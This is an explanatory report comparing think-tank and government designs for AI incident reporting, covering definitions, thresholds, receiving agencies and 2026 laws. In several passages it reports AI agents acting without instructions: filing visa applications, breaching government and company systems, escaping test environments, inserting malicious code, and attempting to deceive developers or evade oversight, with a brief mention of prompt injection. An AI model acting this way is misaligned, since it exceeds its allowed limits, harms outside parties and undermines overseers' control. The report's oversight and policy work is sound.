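# Think-tank designs for national AI incident reporting systems

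## What incident reporting is and who has designed a national system

AI incident reporting means sending accounts of harm or near-harm from AI systems to an outside body that can learn from them. Governments have long run such systems for aviation, medicines and nuclear power. Since 2024, several think tanks and research institutes have published designs for a national AI incident reporting system, most of them for the United States. The designs differ on which events the system should cover, whether companies should have to report them, and which agency should receive the reports.

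Aviation shows how incident reporting works. Suppose a pilot taxiing at night misreads a worn marking and stops with the aircraft's nose over the edge of a runway in use. Another aircraft lands without hitting it. The pilot reports the event to the Aviation Safety Reporting System, a confidential channel that the space agency NASA runs for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American civil aviation. One such report might be put down to a tired pilot's mistake, but an analyst notices several similar reports from the same airport, which suggest that the marking is the problem. The analyst passes on a warning, and the airport repaints the marking.

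In *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, a brief from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, Dixon and Frase (2024) use "incident reporting" only for reports to an independent external organisation. This definition excludes a company's own bug tracker and complaints that customers send to the company.

### Incidents, near misses and hazards

Several of the designs take their central term from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries. As Perset and Aranda (2024), in *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms*, put it for the OECD, an AI incident is an event or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads, directly or indirectly, to harm. The harm may be:

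- injury or damage to people's health;
- disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a violation of human rights, or of laws that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights;
- harm to property, communities or the environment.

Under this broad definition, psychological harm counts as harm to health, a company's financial loss counts as harm to property, and deliberate misuse counts as use. Training a model on proprietary material can qualify as an incident even before anyone has deployed the model.

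*AI Incidents* (Dixon and Frase, 2025), CSET's second brief, uses a fake AI-generated image of an explosion at a US government building, which briefly pushed down the American stock market in 2023, as an example of an incident. A near miss is an event that could have caused the same harms as an incident but did not, through luck or because someone intervened. The brief's example is an autonomous car that fails to stop at a stop sign when no other car is at the junction. A hazard is an unsafe condition that can exist without any event. If the car's vision software cannot recognise a stop sign half hidden by leaves, the hazard exists from the day the company installs the software, even if no car has yet encountered such a sign.

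CSET and the OECD disagree about how to classify near misses, such as a car running a stop sign at an empty junction. Perset and Aranda, writing for the OECD, sort events by whether harm was actual or only potential, so they count near misses as hazards. Dixon and Frase, writing for CSET, keep the OECD's wording for incidents but make near misses a separate category, because they want the law to require companies to report incidents and near misses while generally leaving reports of hazards voluntary. A law that used the OECD's categories could not easily make that distinction. It would not cover the car if it required reports only of incidents, and if it required reports of hazards too, developers would have to report every weakness that could plausibly lead to harm, which for a general-purpose chatbot is a very long list.

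Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, found no consensus definition of an AI incident as of July 2025. Their own working definition covers harm and near misses but excludes hazards. In October 2026, three US federal bodies added a definition that does not depend on harm: NIST (the National Institute of Standards and Technology), CISA (the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency) and the National Security Agency (NSA). Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, explains that their guidance on training and evaluating AI agents, systems that carry out tasks by themselves, describes a "control incident" in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits or human oversight its operator has put in place. Such an event counts even if it affects nobody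 outside the developer. Hoefer's example is a model that Anthropic was testing, which filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a live State Department website when the practice form failed to load. The department processed none of them. Because it is hard to identify a harm under the OECD's definition, the episode would probably be classed there as a hazard.

### Why press reports were not enough

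Private and international bodies already collect reports of AI incidents. The best-known collection, the AI Incident Database, dates to 2018, when the engineer Sean McGregor set out to give AI a shared record of failures like those in aviation and nuclear power. McGregor recalls in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* (2026) that companies were repeating the same mistakes because nobody had built a way to learn from them. Members of the public submit press articles to the database, and editors check, group and classify them. By September 2023, it held 2,813 reports about 547 incidents, according to Dixon and Frase. A second collection, the AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies Repository, works in a similar way and had more than 1,100 entries by July 2023. The OECD runs a third, the AI Incidents Monitor. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*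 (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) describes it as identifying incidents and hazards in reputable news outlets in real time, with plans to let outsiders submit reports later.

All three depend heavily on journalists, which is the most common complaint in the designs. In *Message Incoming*, a memo for the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), Croxton, Robusto and colleagues (2024) call the incidents that reach the media "likely a small fraction of the total". This is a reasonable guess, but they give no figure. In aviation, by contrast, one study cited by Wei and Heim estimated that 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft reached the FAA's reporting systems. A press-based record probably misses near misses most often, since journalists don't report on a car that runs a stop sign at an empty junction.

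Even the number of incidents that made the news is uncertain. In June 2024 the Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR), a British think tank, published *AI incident reporting*, a policy paper by Tommy Shaffer Shane. The paper puts the number that news outlets had recorded since 2014 at more than 10,000, almost twenty times the AI Incident Database's total nine months earlier. Nine months of growth is unlikely to account for a gap of that size. Differences in what each collection counts as one incident probably explain most of it. Dixon and Frase found this kind of mismatch between the two databases they examined. Each classified harm in its own way and gathered different facts about each case, so a researcher could not readily combine them. They also noted that the databases relied on volunteers and private donations.

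Wei and Heim add that the independent databases often lack the information an engineer would need to prevent a repeat. A news story can establish that a chatbot gave dangerous advice, but it rarely includes the model version, the safeguards in place or the log of what the system did. Developers have this information but have contributed little; most of the AI Incident Database's top contributors come from civil society. McGregor, the database's founder, concedes that after eight years, his hope that companies and governments would share their own incident data has largely failed. Companies fear that a written record of harm will surface in a lawsuit, and governments find it politically harder to collect data that exposes powerful firms to liability than data about security flaws.

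Events in 2026 have strengthened the case for national incident reporting. When one of OpenAI's agents breached an Australian government portal for Medicare statistics, the company took a month to tell the government and then wrote to a general public inbox. When Google's Gemini hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's test, Google told the public nearly two months later, after *The Wall Street Journal* had asked for comment. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) cites both cases as evidence that companies currently decide for themselves how, when and what to report. The cases support a narrower claim than some of the designs make, which is that reporting is most needed when an event happens inside a developer's systems or when only the developer can trace it to a model. For a deepfake that moves a market, the press is a good source, and a government form would add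 little.

### The designs

CSET's two briefs form the broadest of the designs. For the first, Dixon and Frase examined how healthcare, transport and cybersecurity collect incidents. Voluntary reporting in healthcare had missed incidents and yielded data that nobody could compare. Transport had investigative boards that traced root causes and turned them into safety measures, and in cybersecurity the US government had been replacing voluntary standards with legal mandates. They concluded that any one kind of reporting fails when it stands alone, and proposed a hybrid:

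- Mandatory reporting, in which the law obliges organisations to report certain incidents.
- Voluntary reporting, which invites reports from organisations and individuals whom the duty does not reach.
- Citizen reporting, which is open to the public, journalists and watchdog groups.

The 2024 brief proposed a federated framework, in which one central authority would set minimum rules and each agency would adapt them to its own sector. An independent agency would investigate significant incidents. The brief left what a report should contain for later, and CSET published a standard list of components in January 2025.

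The design from FAS and Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group in Washington, is entirely voluntary. In a memo for FAS, Croxton and colleagues asked Congress to create an AI Incident Reporting Hub, most likely at NIST, to which companies, researchers and members of the public could report in confidence. They estimated its cost at $10 million to $25 million a year. *Establishing an AI Incident Reporting Database*, which memo co-author David Robusto wrote for ARI in January 2025, sets out the same hub and again places it at NIST. The hub would use the OECD's definitions of incident and hazard, which together cover near misses without naming them.

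In *AIs' threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025), Alejandro Ortega of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research proposes a mandatory reporting scheme to protect national security. Providers of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems, would have to notify a government agency within 24 hours of discovering an incident. This duty would apply only once they had released a system to the public. The agency could coordinate an emergency response, examine the system for causes, and then require every relevant provider to improve its security and safety procedures. The scheme covers only extreme threats to national security, so it would exclude the discriminatory tenant-screening software that Robusto wants the hub to record.

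In CLTR's paper on the United Kingdom, Shaffer Shane argues that the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which leads on AI policy, should learn of novel harms through a reporting process rather than from the news. The paper recommends three immediate steps. The government would report incidents in its own use of AI in public services. DSIT would ask regulators and experts where the worst gaps are. It would also build up the staff and systems to monitor, investigate and respond to incidents, perhaps with a pilot database.

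The newest proposal comes from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research institute, in a policy brief by Zaheed Kara. Some reporting duties were already law by September 2026, and the brief, *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, makes seven recommendations for improving them in the American states and the European Union. Kara recommends extending mandatory reporting to near misses and to incidents that occur while a developer is still training or testing a model, and requiring independent investigation of serious incidents.

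| Design | Date | Country | Receiving agency | Compulsory? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dixon and Frase, CSET | March 2024 and January 2025 | United States | An independent external body: a government agency, professional association or oversight body | Yes for certain incidents, alongside voluntary and citizen reports |
| Shaffer Shane, CLTR | June 2024 | United Kingdom | DSIT | The three first steps place no duty on companies |
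| Croxton and colleagues, FAS; Robusto, ARI | June 2024; January 2025 | United States | NIST | No |
| Ortega, Apollo Research | 2025 | United States | "A government agency" | Yes, for providers of frontier AI |
| Kara, GovAI | September 2026 | US states and the European Union | The authorities that existing laws designate | Yes, as an extension of existing duties |

The CSET, FAS–ARI and Apollo proposals are full designs that cover the event, the report and what the authorities do next. CLTR proposes first steps, and GovAI proposes fixes to existing statutes. Much of the difference is due to timing. In March 2024 Dixon and Frase could find no significant legislative effort in the United States to set up a reporting framework for AI, so they and the others who wrote in the next year or so had to design one from scratch. Kara was able to criticise statutes already in effect and test them against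 a summer's incidents.

Wei and Heim compared incident reporting in nine American industries (nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare) along seven dimensions, from a system's purpose to what follows a report. They wanted to work out when a given design choice suits AI. Because they did not propose a system of their own, their study is the best yardstick for the proposals of those who did. They chose industries whose reporting regimes were already robust, so their sample can show what established systems have in common but not that those features made anyone safer. They also left out security incidents, in which an outsider compromises an AI system, though these are important in Ortega's work and the FAS memo.

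### What the law requires in December 2026

Fischer and Presta found at the end of November 2026 that no federal law in the United States clearly requires a company to report that its AI has broken out of a test environment and entered someone else's systems; existing duties come largely from the states. California's SB 53 gives frontier developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", or 24 hours from discovery if there is an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, which take effect at the beginning of 2027, use essentially the same definition of what to report but allow 72 hours instead of 15 days. In the European Union, the AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to track "serious incidents" and report them without undue delay to the AI Office, the EU body that oversees such models. Another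 article of the Act, which did not yet apply when Wei and Heim wrote in July 2025, provides for reports to national regulators. They counted China and the EU as the only jurisdictions with reporting mandates for general-purpose AI; the United Kingdom had no comparable duty at the time.

The deadlines are strict, but the thresholds for reporting are high. Fischer and Presta judge that none of the breakouts up to the end of November had clearly met the states' definition. GovAI points out that, according to California officials, even the intrusion by OpenAI agents into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, fell below the state's threshold for mandatory reporting. The EU's threshold is less clear. A "serious incident" under the AI Act arguably requires death or injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, an infringement of fundamental rights or serious harm to property. The European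 Commission's non-binding guidance adds cybersecurity breaches to the list.

*Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) reported that the visa applications spurred the first "action" of the White House's new AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force. The task force announced that developers must disclose incidents immediately, although they had no procedure for doing so. It then put Emil Michael, a senior official at the Department of War, in charge of designing one. The October guidance from NIST and the two security agencies sets up channels for sharing incidents and near misses, but Hoefer describes its practices as voluntary.

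Congress is considering bills for both voluntary and mandatory reporting. The House Science Committee Republicans' summary, *H.R. 9333, AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act*, describes a voluntary programme at NIST to collect reports of AI vulnerabilities and failures, along with a national database, similar to the hub that FAS and ARI proposed. The AI Incident Reporting Act, introduced by Representative Nathaniel Moran of Texas, would require companies to notify the Department of Commerce within seven days of discovering certain dangerous incidents, including attempts by a model to evade human oversight. For the most serious threats, the department would have 48 hours to inform Congress, PYMNTS reported. House committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer of 2026, including one that would require developers of advanced AI to report incidents. None of the 11 had reached the House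 floor by mid-September, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026).

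## Deciding what the system is for and which events it covers

A government might want incident reports to learn from failures and prevent repeats, to hold companies to account for harm, or to respond to an ongoing emergency. The choice affects almost every later decision, because each purpose needs a different kind of report. Officials trying to stop an AI-assisted attack on a power grid need a phone call within hours, even if the caller knows very little. Engineers studying why a safeguard keeps failing need many detailed accounts of small events, and can wait weeks for them. A regulator building a case against a negligent developer needs evidence of who knew what and when, but the developer's lawyers will want to keep that information out of even a candid account.

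### Learning, accountability and emergencies

The best evidence on how these purposes interact comes from Wei and Heim's comparison of nine American industries. They started with 22 safety-critical industries drawn from 11 earlier articles. They kept an industry if information about its reporting systems was public and well documented, if at least two kinds of people or organisations could report, and if the systems were not mainly for emergencies. They excluded financial services, shipping and the car industry, among others. They then gathered regulations, official guidance and academic studies on individual systems in the remaining nine industries and classified each system by its design.

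Wei and Heim distinguish learning systems from accountability systems. A learning system prevents future harm by helping people improve products and procedures. An accountability system imposes penalties or corrective action for past harm, or deters carelessness. They found that few systems pursue both goals, because the goals often call for opposite choices. If a regulator invites companies to report their own mistakes but also fines companies for mistakes, companies will keep quiet and the regulator will learn little. Wei and Heim suggest that a government that wants both may need two systems, such as a confidential channel like the one in aviation and a separate channel through which citizens' complaints can lead to audits.

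Combined systems are rare, but Wei and Heim allow that some may serve both goals in practice. The goals conflict most where reporting is voluntary. A company that is legally required to report must do so even if it fears a fine, and the exposure can itself be useful. Wei and Heim cite a study by Kesari of American states that made companies report cybersecurity incidents to the state attorney general. Consumer complaints of identity theft fell by 10.1% on average, possibly because companies became more careful. But a company can meet a reporting requirement with a guarded report, from which engineers will learn less.

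Wei and Heim set emergency response aside because it requires a very different design. It is central to Ortega's national security scheme, in which an agency could bring together grid operators and other agencies to restore power after an AI-assisted attack. One of Ortega's precedents is the FAA's closure of American airspace in 2001, within an hour of the first plane hitting the World Trade Center. Ortega's agency would also conduct investigations that serve learning and issue orders to developers, which Wei and Heim would class as accountability, so it would combine all three purposes.

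Nuclear power offers some support for this combination. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission takes urgent notifications, investigates accidents and rewrites safety rules afterwards. But since the Three Mile Island accident of 1979 it has also kept at least two of its own staff at every plant, so its experience may not carry over to a system in which developers have to notice and report their own incidents.

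The British design has more modest aims, which do not include penalties. Shaffer Shane wants reports so that the government can track harm in real settings and adjust its rules, coordinate the response to major incidents, and spot early warnings of larger harms. The hub that FAS and ARI proposed is voluntary and confidential, which suits learning but would make it a weak tool for accountability.

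### Seven choices in every design

Purpose is the first of seven dimensions in Wei and Heim's framework. Any reporting system takes a position on each of them, whether or not its designers meant to:

- Policy goal: learning or accountability.
- Actors: who submits reports and who receives them. Users, victims, outside experts, companies, their employees and governments can all take part.
- Type of incident: safety, rights or security.
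- Level of risk materialisation, which is how close the event came to harm. The scale runs from a hazard to a "situation", then a near miss and finally a harm event.
- Enforcement: voluntary or compulsory.
- Anonymity: whether the reporter's identity is open, confidential or unknown even to the people who run the system.
- Post-reporting actions: sharing information with other bodies, disclosing it to the public, auditing the company or taking regulatory action.

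A "situation" is a hazard in an environment where it could cause harm. For example, vision software that cannot recognise a half-hidden stop sign is a hazard in the laboratory and becomes a situation once a car uses it on the road.

Wei and Heim applied the framework to 30 earlier articles and policy papers on AI incident reporting. Only three covered all seven dimensions. Twenty-one did not discuss anonymity, 18 did not discuss whether reporting would be compulsory, and 14 did not discuss what would happen after a report arrived.

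Two of the dimensions, the type of incident and the level of risk, determine which events a system covers. A safety incident harms people, property or the environment outside the AI system, a rights incident violates someone's legal or human rights, and in a security incident an outsider exploits a weakness in the system. The categories overlap, since someone may break a chatbot's safeguards to hurt a third person. They still need different handling, because publishing the details of a safety problem helps other developers avoid it, while publishing a security hole may help attackers.

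Most of the systems that Wei and Heim examined do not accept both safety and rights reports. CSET and ARI both use the OECD's definition, which covers safety and rights, so their proposed systems would have to handle both. They would need staff who understand discrimination law as well as staff who understand model failures.

### Near misses and hazards

An agency writing a reporting threshold can accept reports of any possible problem, publish a list of reportable events, or set a test based on outcomes, the system's behaviour or breaches of procedure. Wei and Heim could not say which approach would suit AI best.

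CSET's test is based on outcomes, and its duty to report generally extends only as far as near misses, whereas Robusto's hub for ARI also covers hazards. Under Wei and Heim's definition, a hazard can be a capability of the model itself, which testers may discover long before anything goes wrong. A hub with this scope could receive a report that a model can help plan a cyberattack, even if nobody has used it for one. This broad scope is easier to defend in ARI's voluntary system than it would be in a compulsory one.

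The main argument for including near misses is that they are common. In one hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, fewer than 1% of reported safety incidents caused major harm and 82% caused none. Another estimate puts near misses at up to 300 times the number of harmful events. If AI is like medicine, a system that accepts only reports of actual harm misses most of the evidence. But nobody knows the ratio for AI. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, found no widely adopted system for tracking AI near misses that could be used to calculate it.

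Having many reports also helps with interpretation. Hoefer argues that one strange event is easy to dismiss as a fluke, while a collection of reports can show which failures recur and which safeguards catch them. It can also show which behaviours look alarming in tests but rarely lead to harm, so a near-miss register could sometimes be a reason to worry less.

### Four gaps in the United Kingdom

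Shaffer Shane started from a practical question, which was what DSIT would fail to hear about if it relied on existing regulators. The paper identifies four kinds of incident:

- failures of highly capable general models, such as discrimination or agents that pursue the wrong goals;
- failures in the government's own use of AI, for instance when a system wrongly cuts off someone's benefits or misjudges a student's exam;
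- misuse, such as disinformation campaigns or attempts to develop biological weapons;
- harm from AI companions, tutors and therapists, to which people may confide a great deal. The paper's example is a Belgian man whom an AI system encouraged to end his own life in 2023.

This approach suits a country that leaves most AI regulation to sector regulators, because it directs the new system to areas that no regulator monitors. However, the four gaps include events as different as a wrongly marked exam and a plot to build a biological weapon, so DSIT would still have to decide how serious an event must be to warrant a report. Shaffer Shane would use the consultation with regulators and experts to decide where to begin.

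The problem remained more than two years after the paper was published. In *Guardrails for growth* (November 2026), the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee listed the absence of mandatory incident reporting among ten critical gaps in the UK's framework for AI safety. Another was weak control over how developers train models and use them internally before release. The UK's AI Security Institute depends on developers' voluntary cooperation, which the committee noted does not guarantee that they will disclose incidents.

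### Ortega's national security case

Ortega has a different objection to the OECD's wording. A serious hazard, under the OECD's definition, is an event that "could plausibly lead" to serious harm. Suppose a developer learns that someone will use its system to strengthen an attack that floods a water treatment plant's computers with traffic. The staff on duty may include no expert on cybersecurity or water systems, so they may not know whether serious harm is plausible, and they have only hours to decide. Ortega would have the developer do most of this thinking in advance:

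1. Before releasing a frontier system to the public, the developer writes a "national security case", a structured argument that the system does not pose a national security risk. One of its main claims might be that the system poses no unacceptable cyber threat.
2. The developer breaks this down into narrower claims about particular users and attacks. For example, it might claim that the system cannot meaningfully help a technical person without cybersecurity expertise to carry out a man-in-the-middle attack, which means secretly intercepting communications, on critical infrastructure.
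3. The developer supports each narrow claim with evidence, usually from tests. In a "human uplift" study, novices look for software vulnerabilities with and without the system's help. If the help makes no difference, the study supports the claim.
4. After release, any event that weakens a claim counts as an incident. If the developer discovers that the system is coaching someone through a man-in-the-middle attack on an electricity substation, the claim is false and the developer must report the event, even if the power stays on.

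The idea is similar to how nuclear power works, where utilities report the failure of a safeguard even if the safeguard wasn't needed at the time. In 2024, one utility told the NRC that a secondary containment facility, which helps keep radiation in after a meltdown, had been out of operation for eight hours, even though there was no sign of a meltdown.

Ortega acknowledges that the scheme gives developers a reason to claim as little as possible, since an event cannot undermine a claim they never made. The agency could address this by reviewing each case before release and insisting on certain broad claims, including that the developer's list of risks is complete. That would close the loophole but make the scheme less clear, because deciding whether an event undermines the claim that a system poses no "unacceptable" cyber threat takes much the same judgement as deciding whether harm is "plausible".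 Ortega also leaves open how much evidence it takes to weaken a claim.

Progress in AI could also make the scheme produce many more reports than Ortega expected. When Ortega wrote, public systems did not appear to pose much danger, so a developer could often argue that its model was unable to help an attacker. US guidance from October 2026 treats advanced cyber capabilities as a feature of the leading systems. A developer of such a system would instead have to argue that its safeguards prevent misuse, and each successful attempt to get round them might then count as an incident.

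### Incidents inside the developer

Under Ortega's proposal, the duty to report begins when a system reaches the public, although Ortega notes that developers could in principle write similar cases for internal use. Several of the most worrying events of 2026 happened before public release. AI agents broke out of test environments and into other companies' systems, and tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project. In the GovAI brief, Kara observes that the public found out about these events only because independent researchers, government evaluators, the breached companies or the developers themselves chose to disclose them.

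This is why Kara wants reporting laws to cover a developer's internal use of a model, as well as training and testing. Some of the 2026 incidents, including the Hugging Face breach, led to voluntary investigations that produced concrete lessons about building safer systems, but those investigations were limited in scope and left important questions unanswered. If reporting starts only at release, other developers may never receive such lessons. Wei and Heim similarly kept their definition of an incident independent of release, because a model acting autonomously can cause harm before it has any customers.

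The US government's October guidance, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (NIST, NSA and CISA, 2026), is about this kind of event. It uses the Trump administration's term "super intelligence", or SI, for the most advanced AI. Under its full definition of a control incident, an agent's significant actions count as uninstructed only if neither the operator nor an attacker directed the agent to take them. The operator may have stated the limits the agent breaks or left them implicit, and the incident can occur in development, evaluation or use.

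The agencies define a control near miss as an event that did not become a control incident but "presented a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of doing so". In such an event, an agent almost overstepped its limits but may not have come close to hurting anyone, which CSET's Dixon and Frase require for a near miss. If an agent tries to get out of its test environment and fails, the attempt could be a near miss under the federal definition but only evidence of a hazard under CSET's.

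The agencies distinguish a control incident, in which the AI system is the source of the trouble, from an ordinary cybersecurity incident, in which a computer system or its information is the target. An event can be both, as when an agent hacks another company without instructions. But an agent can also cause a control incident by operating physical equipment, contacting outsiders or spending money without permission.

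The definition of a control incident mostly excludes deliberate misuse. If an attacker hides instructions in a web page and an agent follows them, the agencies treat the agent's actions as instructed, so this is not a control incident. A user tricking a chatbot into helping with a weapon is not one either, although such users are among the main threats that Ortega's scheme is meant to catch.

The guidance leaves developers much discretion. They have to judge which actions are "significant" and what their own implicit policies were. The agencies ask developers to set their own criteria and severity scores, and list severity scoring as an area for future work.

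Other federal work covers a wider range of events. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a bulletin on a report from a meeting that May, includes attacks on AI systems as well as harm from misuse, malfunction and unintended actions. The White House task force is also interested in hacks and jailbreaks, according to Hoefer.

| Proposal | What makes an event reportable | Near misses | Hazards | Events before public release |
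|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dixon and Frase, CSET | Harm or near-harm of the kinds the OECD lists | Yes | Voluntary reports | Yes, because the OECD's definition includes development |
| Robusto, ARI | An incident or hazard as the OECD defines them | Yes, as hazards | Yes | Yes, for the same reason |
| Ortega, Apollo Research | An event that weakens a claim in the national security case | Yes | Only if an event exposes them | No |
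| Kara, GovAI | The definitions in state and EU law, with wider scope | Yes | Not among the recommendations | Yes |
| NIST, NSA and CISA | An agent oversteps its operator's limits without instructions | Yes | No separate category | Yes |

### How broad the threshold should be

A broad threshold brings in more evidence and more noise. Wei and Heim warn that a very low threshold can overwhelm an agency with reports of doubtful value, especially if many are complaints about a product that simply works badly. Sidhu and colleagues note that developers already have a similar problem, because their automated monitors raise so many alerts that staff must spend considerable time sorting real incidents from false alarms. A government that asked every developer to pass on anything suspicious would take over part of that work without ready access to the developers' logs. It would also add work for the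 people filing, and burdensome forms discourage reporting. High volume alone need not make a system fail. The aviation system that NASA runs had taken in more than two million reports by 2023 and regularly issued hazard warnings.

California's law shows how few incidents a narrow threshold can cover. It lists four kinds of critical safety incident, according to Sidhu and colleagues. Two require death or bodily injury, and a third requires harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised. Only the fourth, in which a model deceives its developer in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, can apply before anyone is harmed. An earlier version of New York's law set the reporting threshold at harm on the scale of 100 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars in damage. A system with such a threshold would have no incidents to study in most years.

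A threshold can also cover too few developers. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, argue that New York's focus on frontier companies leaves out serious risks from openly available models and the agents people build with them. In June 2026, researchers at the University of Toronto showed that models running on local machines could power a computer worm that changes its strategy as it spreads. If a criminal released such a worm, there might be no frontier developer with the records to report it. Ortega's scheme has the same weakness, since the paper leaves open whether and how it would apply to models that anyone can download.

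Exemptions and vague wording can narrow a reporting threshold that seems broad. Some American states excused companies from reporting data breaches if the stolen data was encrypted, so companies did not report breaches even when the thieves had also taken the encryption key. Kesari's study, which Wei and Heim cite, found that complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1% in states that closed the loophole. In the car industry, federal rules were unclear about which documents on safety defects manufacturers had to hand over, and this let them deny that a problem was related to safety. One manufacturer later issued a voluntary recall for the problems that investigators had raised.

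A government can avoid some of this by using more than one threshold, as CSET does by separating compulsory from voluntary reports. Wei and Heim describe a similar arrangement in other industries, where national systems focus on severe incidents and on smaller ones that may predict something worse. Local and company-run systems have a lower threshold and forward to the national system only the incidents that others could learn from. This is harder to do for AI because most of these local and company-run systems do not exist yet, and some developers still have no way for users to report harm.

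The agency should be able to tell from its own records whether the threshold is too broad. If it is, the number of reports will rise while the share that leads to any action falls, and reports will wait longer before anyone reads them. Duplicates and ordinary product complaints will make up more of the total.

A threshold that is too high is harder for the agency to detect from its own register, which could be empty because the industry is safe or because the definition is too narrow. The agency needs an outside measure for comparison, such as the consumer complaints Kesari used. If journalists, researchers and hacked companies keep revealing events that were never reported to the agency, the threshold is probably too high. Another warning sign is a register in which nearly every entry involves serious harm, since harmless events are far more common in other industries. Under Ortega's scheme,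 officials could also check whether developers make fewer or vaguer claims with each new release. If one company reports an event and another doesn't report a similar one, the wording of the definition may be at fault.

These comparisons won't work until the agency decides how to count incidents. Sidhu and colleagues say the field has not settled whether a model that fails in the same way in thousands of separate deployments has caused one incident or thousands. Changing the counting rule could make the same year appear to have few incidents or many.

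## Choosing the agency that receives reports

ARI and FAS propose NIST, the American standards agency, to receive incident reports. CLTR proposes DSIT, the British department that leads on AI policy. Ortega, of Apollo Research, wants an agency that can act on threats to national security but doesn't name one. Dixon and Frase, of CSET, don't name one either, because they expect many agencies to take part under common rules. Much of the disagreement is about whether companies will be open with an agency that can punish them, and whether an agency without that power can do much with what it learns.

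### Regulators and neutral hosts

In the nine industries that Wei and Heim studied, regulators generally run the systems that companies must report to. Regulators also take reports from the public, and Wei and Heim cite evidence that this has made products safer, especially where the regulator can act on a complaint. Agencies that don't regulate mostly run systems meant for learning, which don't penalize the companies or employees who report.

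A company has reason to prefer reporting to an agency that cannot fine it. Wei and Heim add that regulators have their own reputations to protect. Suppose a health regulator approves a diagnostic AI system, and hospitals then report wrong diagnoses. Each report makes the approval look too lenient, so the regulator's officials may be less willing to seek more reports than an agency that had no part in the approval.

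The best-known neutral host is NASA, which runs the confidential aviation system for the FAA. The Federal Railroad Administration set up a similar system, also run by NASA, but Wei and Heim report that only 23 of 800 American railway companies took part. Some of those later withdrew because they thought the programme was ineffective. A neutral host is therefore not enough to bring in reports. Participation is also an early sign of whether a government has chosen well. If most large developers have filed nothing after a year or two, while journalists keep finding incidents, the developers probably don't trust the host or see no benefit in reporting.

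The agency that receives reports need not be the one that handles them. The US Coast Guard's National Response Center is a single point of contact for ecological damage, railway accidents and suspicious activity at sea. Its staff pass each report to the responsible agency, so callers don't need to know which one that is. The FAA has taken the opposite approach, with at least eight voluntary programmes for pilots, dispatchers, technicians and other groups. It can fit each programme to the people who use it, but the approach would be harder to copy for AI, where anyone from a model tester to a tenant could file a report.

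### The case for NIST

In the FAS memo, Croxton and colleagues compare NIST with NASA. NIST works closely with companies to write standards and guidance, and it doesn't enforce rules. Robusto points to NIST's AI safety consortium, which had nearly 300 members. NIST's researchers could also use the reports to build a classification of incidents and to write new guidance.

Wei and Heim note that the FAA built a very collaborative relationship with airlines through its voluntary programmes, and that a similar relationship in AI might raise fears that companies had captured the agency. This concern matters less for NIST, which has no rules to enforce, but its guidance can still influence what regulators and courts expect of a careful developer.

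Both memos also cite NIST's experience with the National Vulnerability Database, a public catalogue of software flaws. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because NIST does not collect the flaws itself. They go first to a separate list, Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures, which the non-profit MITRE runs with money from CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency. NIST's experts then analyse the entries. The database shows that NIST can analyse flaws that others have collected, not that it can persuade a company to admit a failure in confidence. It also records weaknesses in software, which the OECD would call hazards, rather than incidents in which a weakness caused harm.

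Part of Croxton and colleagues' argument is out of date because it relied on President Biden's executive order on AI, which gave NIST a role in testing AI systems. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but NIST kept a leading role. *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026), a presentation by two NIST staff members, shows that the Trump administration's AI Action Plan put NIST in charge of getting AI into standards and frameworks for incident response. This job is narrower than running the hub, since Wei and Heim read the plan as mostly about security incidents. NIST still listed sharing incident information as future work after its May 2026 workshop, which drew more than 400 participants.

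NIST's neutrality would also depend on who else received its reports. Croxton and colleagues would let the hub's staff share incidents with the Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which can take companies to court. They also say the government should limit retribution against organisations that report voluntarily. Without such limits, a developer who expected NIST to forward a report to the FTC would gain little from NIST's own lack of enforcement power.

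### Testing the case against CISA

CISA is the obvious alternative because it already funds and manages several reporting systems. Croxton and colleagues reject it because they see no reason to think it has the expertise to deal with algorithmic discrimination or with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats.

CISA's record gives this some support. In 2024 it ran an exercise on AI incidents with more than 50 experts from government and industry. According to SecurityWeek, the exercise focused on events that threaten the confidentiality, integrity or availability of an AI system, or of the systems and information connected to it. A tenant-screening program can unfairly reject Black applicants while running normally and without being attacked, and an exercise like this would not cover that harm.

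But NIST's work on incident response has had a similar focus. *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents* (Nelson, 2026), a NIST presentation, used a working definition shared with CISA's playbook, under which an AI system is the victim or target of an incident. NIST has more general expertise in AI, but neither memo shows that NIST's staff know more about housing law or nerve agents than CISA's staff do. The FAS memo weakens its own case on weapons by praising the work on AI and weapons threats at the Department of Homeland Security, which CISA is part of.

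No agency employs experts on everything from tenant screening to nerve agents, so whichever agency receives the reports will have to forward some to others. In-house expertise is therefore a poor basis for choosing between NIST and CISA, and speed and trust are better ones.

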